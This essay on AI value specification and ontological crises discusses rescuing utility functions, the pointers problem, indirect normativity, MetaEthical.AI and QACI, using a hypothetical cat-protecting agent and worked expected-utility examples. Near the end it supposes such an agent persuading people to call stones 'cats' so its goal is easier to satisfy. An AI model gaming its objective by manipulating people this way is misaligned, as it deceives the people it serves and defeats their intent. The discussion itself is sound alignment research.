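In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes what an agent should value once it has found what its terms refer to. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, wanting the world to be warm and not merely to feel warm themselves. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People might despair, thinking that the universe contains only moving particles and no heat, or they might conclude that the motion is the heat and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response by default. If X turns out to be composed of Y, the agent should value Y as it valued X, unless there is some further reason not to.

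The discovery about particles alone does not establish this rule. Arbital compares someone who is confused about what to do with their love of warmth to two agents who are not confused. One has dropped warmth from its values, and the other values the motion of particles. Both are consistent and neither has any reason to become like the other, so the confused person can't decide which to imitate just by trying to be consistent. The argument for the rule rests on intuitions the person already has, in particular that it would not be sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

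Sometimes the old category turns out to cover different things. If people had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as a single thing, they would learn that the two are physically different. They might go on valuing both or lose interest in peppers. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses the general task of extending a concept sensibly to circumstances unlike those it came from. Its examples are applying "mass" after the discovery of special relativity and applying "hot dog" to a picture of a new combination of sausage and bread.

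People may also have attached their values to a false theory. Suppose they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that this fluid made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the most similar thing that does, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests instead that they return to the feelings they had before the theory and attach those to the motion of particles. But it is unclear how far back to go. Belief in equal rights historically came partly from the belief that God created all souls equal, and someone who has lost that faith may still want to keep equal rights.

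Under the default rule, if cats turn out to be made of motors and wires, the cat-protecting agent should value motors and wires in that arrangement as it used to value cats. But if there are no cats, only robots that look like them, the rule doesn't apply, because no cat has turned out to be made of anything. People disagree about whether finding motors and wires inside the things we call cats would show that cats are made of them or that there are no cats.

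There was less to dispute about heat, because the motion of particles accounts for everything heat was known to do, such as melting ice and flowing from hotter objects to cooler ones. The robots also do everything people had seen cats do. But many people care about what goes on inside a cat, and the default rule doesn't determine whether that is part of being a cat. The designers' earlier feelings don't settle it either, since their affection may have been for anything that purred or only for a creature that could suffer.

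### Values that depend on people's own models

Wentworth described the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, before his work on natural latents. People's values depend on latent variables in their own models, but people care about the things these variables represent, not just their estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, even though they will never find out.

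Suppose an AI system tries to learn a woman's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. If a world has mass killings in a remote country but the pictures don't show them, she will rank it as high as one without the killings. When the killings do appear, it is probably because journalists reported them, so the system may learn that she objects to killings in the news. Watching how she acts would not be enough either, because she may care about the happiness of people whom her choices never affect.

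To avoid this mistake, the system must find what her variables correspond to outside her head. *The Pointers Problem* asks which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables in her model, and what "correspond" should mean. Like an agent in an ontological crisis, the system must choose between a model that contains her errors and a better one that may lack her variables.

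Some of these variables, such as those for trees, seem to have counterparts that an alien with a very different model could find. Ghosts probably have no counterpart. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, and no translation between models can make ghosts exist. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls such objectives "warrantless goals" and gives the example of an agent told to find a man's sister when the man has no sister. The description "his sister" is clear and the agent knows exactly what would satisfy it, so a better method for translating between models would not help.

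### Objectives written wholly in mathematics

Some designers have tried to avoid words like "cat" and "diamond" altogether. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. "Indirect normativity", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a process that would work out the right values instead of specifying the values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea in one line, where w is a possible world:

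U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains how Christiano makes this exact. The designers construct a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which the brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. U is whatever utility function that brain would come up with. The essay compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define even though nobody can calculate it exactly. The hope is that a capable agent could at least approximate U.

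This proposal fixes the brain model, the environment and the rules of the calculation. Together these determine U, so no observation can change it. Observations can change the agent's opinion only about which world it is in, but further calculation can change its opinion about what U is. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.70 that the simulated person would value the rescue of a machine at 8, and 0.30 that they would value it at 0. After subtracting the usual 3 for a rescue, the expected utility is 5.6 − 3 = 2.6. If further calculation lowers the first credence to 0.20, the expected utility falls to 1.6 − 3 = −1.4, and the agent leaves the machine in the cellar.

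Conditionalization does not cover this kind of learning, because the result of a fixed calculation is a logical truth. A real agent would need something like the logical induction that Demski relies on.

Facts also enter when the designers build the brain model, because they have to base it on measurements of a real person. If the measurements contain an error, the calculation describes somebody slightly different. Even if the agent later discovered the error, it would have no reason to correct it, because the objective refers to the brain model and not to the person. Writing "the person we scanned" instead would allow corrections, but the agent would then have to find that person in its own model of the world. There is a similar difficulty with w. The simulated person has to judge worlds from descriptions, so the designers must choose a base vocabulary in which that person could recognize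 what they cared about. Even if all this succeeds, the simulated person's centuries of reflection must lead to values that the designers would be willing to accept.

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is a computer program meant to define people's values in terms of their actual brains. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world. The program identifies the decision algorithm each brain implements, and then the utility function that algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions without distorting the person's values. It also identifies the events that the brain's concepts refer to, so that the utility function can be applied to the world. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku says the aim is to define people's values as correctly as philosophy allows. A practical system would only estimate those values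 from the data and shortcuts available, but it would have an accurate concept of what it was estimating.

Here the designers fix the rules for deriving values from brains, and the facts about each brain determine the result. For this to work, a brain's physical structure must determine what the person values and what their concepts refer to. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) lists this among the philosophical problems of value learning, since it is unclear how to determine the content of a system's values from its physical or computational structure. Quine's argument about reference poses the same problem. If many assignments of reference fit a brain equally well, the program needs a rule for choosing one, and that rule may determine whether people's concept of a cat refers to animals or to the robots they have been feeding.

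Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", refers to a piece of data instead of a brain. Designers store a long, distinctive string, the question, where a person will read it, and the person later stores an answer. The agent's objective contains the string and a mathematical formula that defines what the person would have answered if a different question had been in its place. The objective builds a utility function from such answers. The string and the formula stay fixed, while the laws of physics and the places where the string occurs are matters of fact. The formula must pick out the occurrence that the person read, not a backup copy or a coincidental match, and it must define what it means to replace one question with another without changing anything else.

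MetaEthical.AI and QACI do not have to define "cat", but the agent must still locate a human brain in the first case and a string of data in the second. A string is easier to specify exactly than an animal, since any change to it makes a different string. But the designers must also describe where the string is, which they can do only by making assumptions about how the world works.

### What people have been calling cats

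Suppose the designers of the cat-protecting agent consider two descriptions of a cat: an animal with a certain anatomy and ancestry, or whatever people have been calling a cat. The agent then learns that the creatures in people's houses that they call cats have always been robots. Under the first description, none of them was ever a cat, and they are worth nothing to the agent. Under the second, the robots are cats, and the agent goes on guarding them.

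The choice of description affects the agent's behaviour even while it is unsure of the facts. Under the first description, a rescue had an expected utility of 2 − 3 = −1 when the agent's credence that the creature in the cellar was an animal fell to 0.20. Under the second description, if people have been calling the creature a cat, a rescue is worth 10 − 3 = 7, whatever the creature is made of. Two agents using these different descriptions could therefore act differently even if they shared all their evidence and all their credences about motors and flesh, and neither had changed its objective.

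Both descriptions handle the robots without difficulty, but other discoveries cause trouble for one or the other.

| What the agent discovers | "Cat" as a kind of animal | "Cat" as whatever people have been calling cats |
|---|---|---|
| The creatures have always been robots | There are no cats in the houses | The robots are cats |
| Robots replaced the animals last week | Only surviving animals are cats | Unclear, since people have used the word for both |
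| The creatures are living bodies with a machine in the skull | Unclear, since a hybrid may or may not be an animal | The hybrids are cats |
| A warehouse on Mars holds a million more robots | They are not cats | Unclear, since nobody has called them anything |

The second description also covers too much, because people call lions, toys and cartoon characters cats. The designers could change it to "the kind to which most of the things people have called cats belong". Suppose people in one town have used the word for 1,000 things over the years, of which the first 960 were animals, now all dead, and the other 40 are robots that still exist. Cats are animals and the town has none left if the agent counts all 1,000, but cats are robots and the town has 40 if it counts only those that still exist. The designers can choose either method, but they need to realize that they have to choose.

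An agent might even change how people use a word. If "cat" means whatever people call a cat, the agent could persuade everyone to use the word for stones, which are easier to keep safe. Arbital suggests treating the boundaries of a category as a historical fact. The designers could refer to what people called cats before the day they gave the instruction. But the agent would then need another rule for kittens born later, such as counting anything of the same kind, and it would again have to know which similarities matter.

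A complete description would work like one of Carnap's functions, which map each possible case to the things a word applies to in that case. If the designers left the function undefined for a case, evidence that the case is actual cannot define it. The agent can learn everything about the hybrids' bodies and still not know whether its instruction covers them.

The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a difficulty for having the agent extend the description by itself, for example by learning from many clear cases. If a method could extend a concept correctly from a limited set of straightforward answers, and doing so required an understanding of human values, the information about those values would have to come from somewhere. One reply was that it comes from assuming a true boundary between the cases that fall under the concept and those that don't. But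 if all the examples were ordinary animals and ordinary appliances, many boundaries would fit them, and some of these would put the robots on one side and some on the other. The agent could choose between them by preferring simple boundaries, but then the designers' definition of simplicity would have settled the matter in advance, even if they had not thought of robots.

The agent could also ask the designers whether its instruction covers robots. Suppose it has a credence of 0.50 that it does, and knows that the creature in the cellar is a robot. If it averages over the two readings, a rescue has an expected utility of 5 − 3 = 2. If asking lowers utility by 0.5, the expected utility of asking is 0.50 × 7 + 0.50 × 0 − 0.5 = 3, so it should ask. Arbital also recommends asking instead of averaging, especially when the readings call for different plans. Both calculations assume that the instruction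 already either covers robots or doesn't. But if the designers had never thought about robots, they might add to the description instead of reporting what it already covered, and two designers might reply differently.
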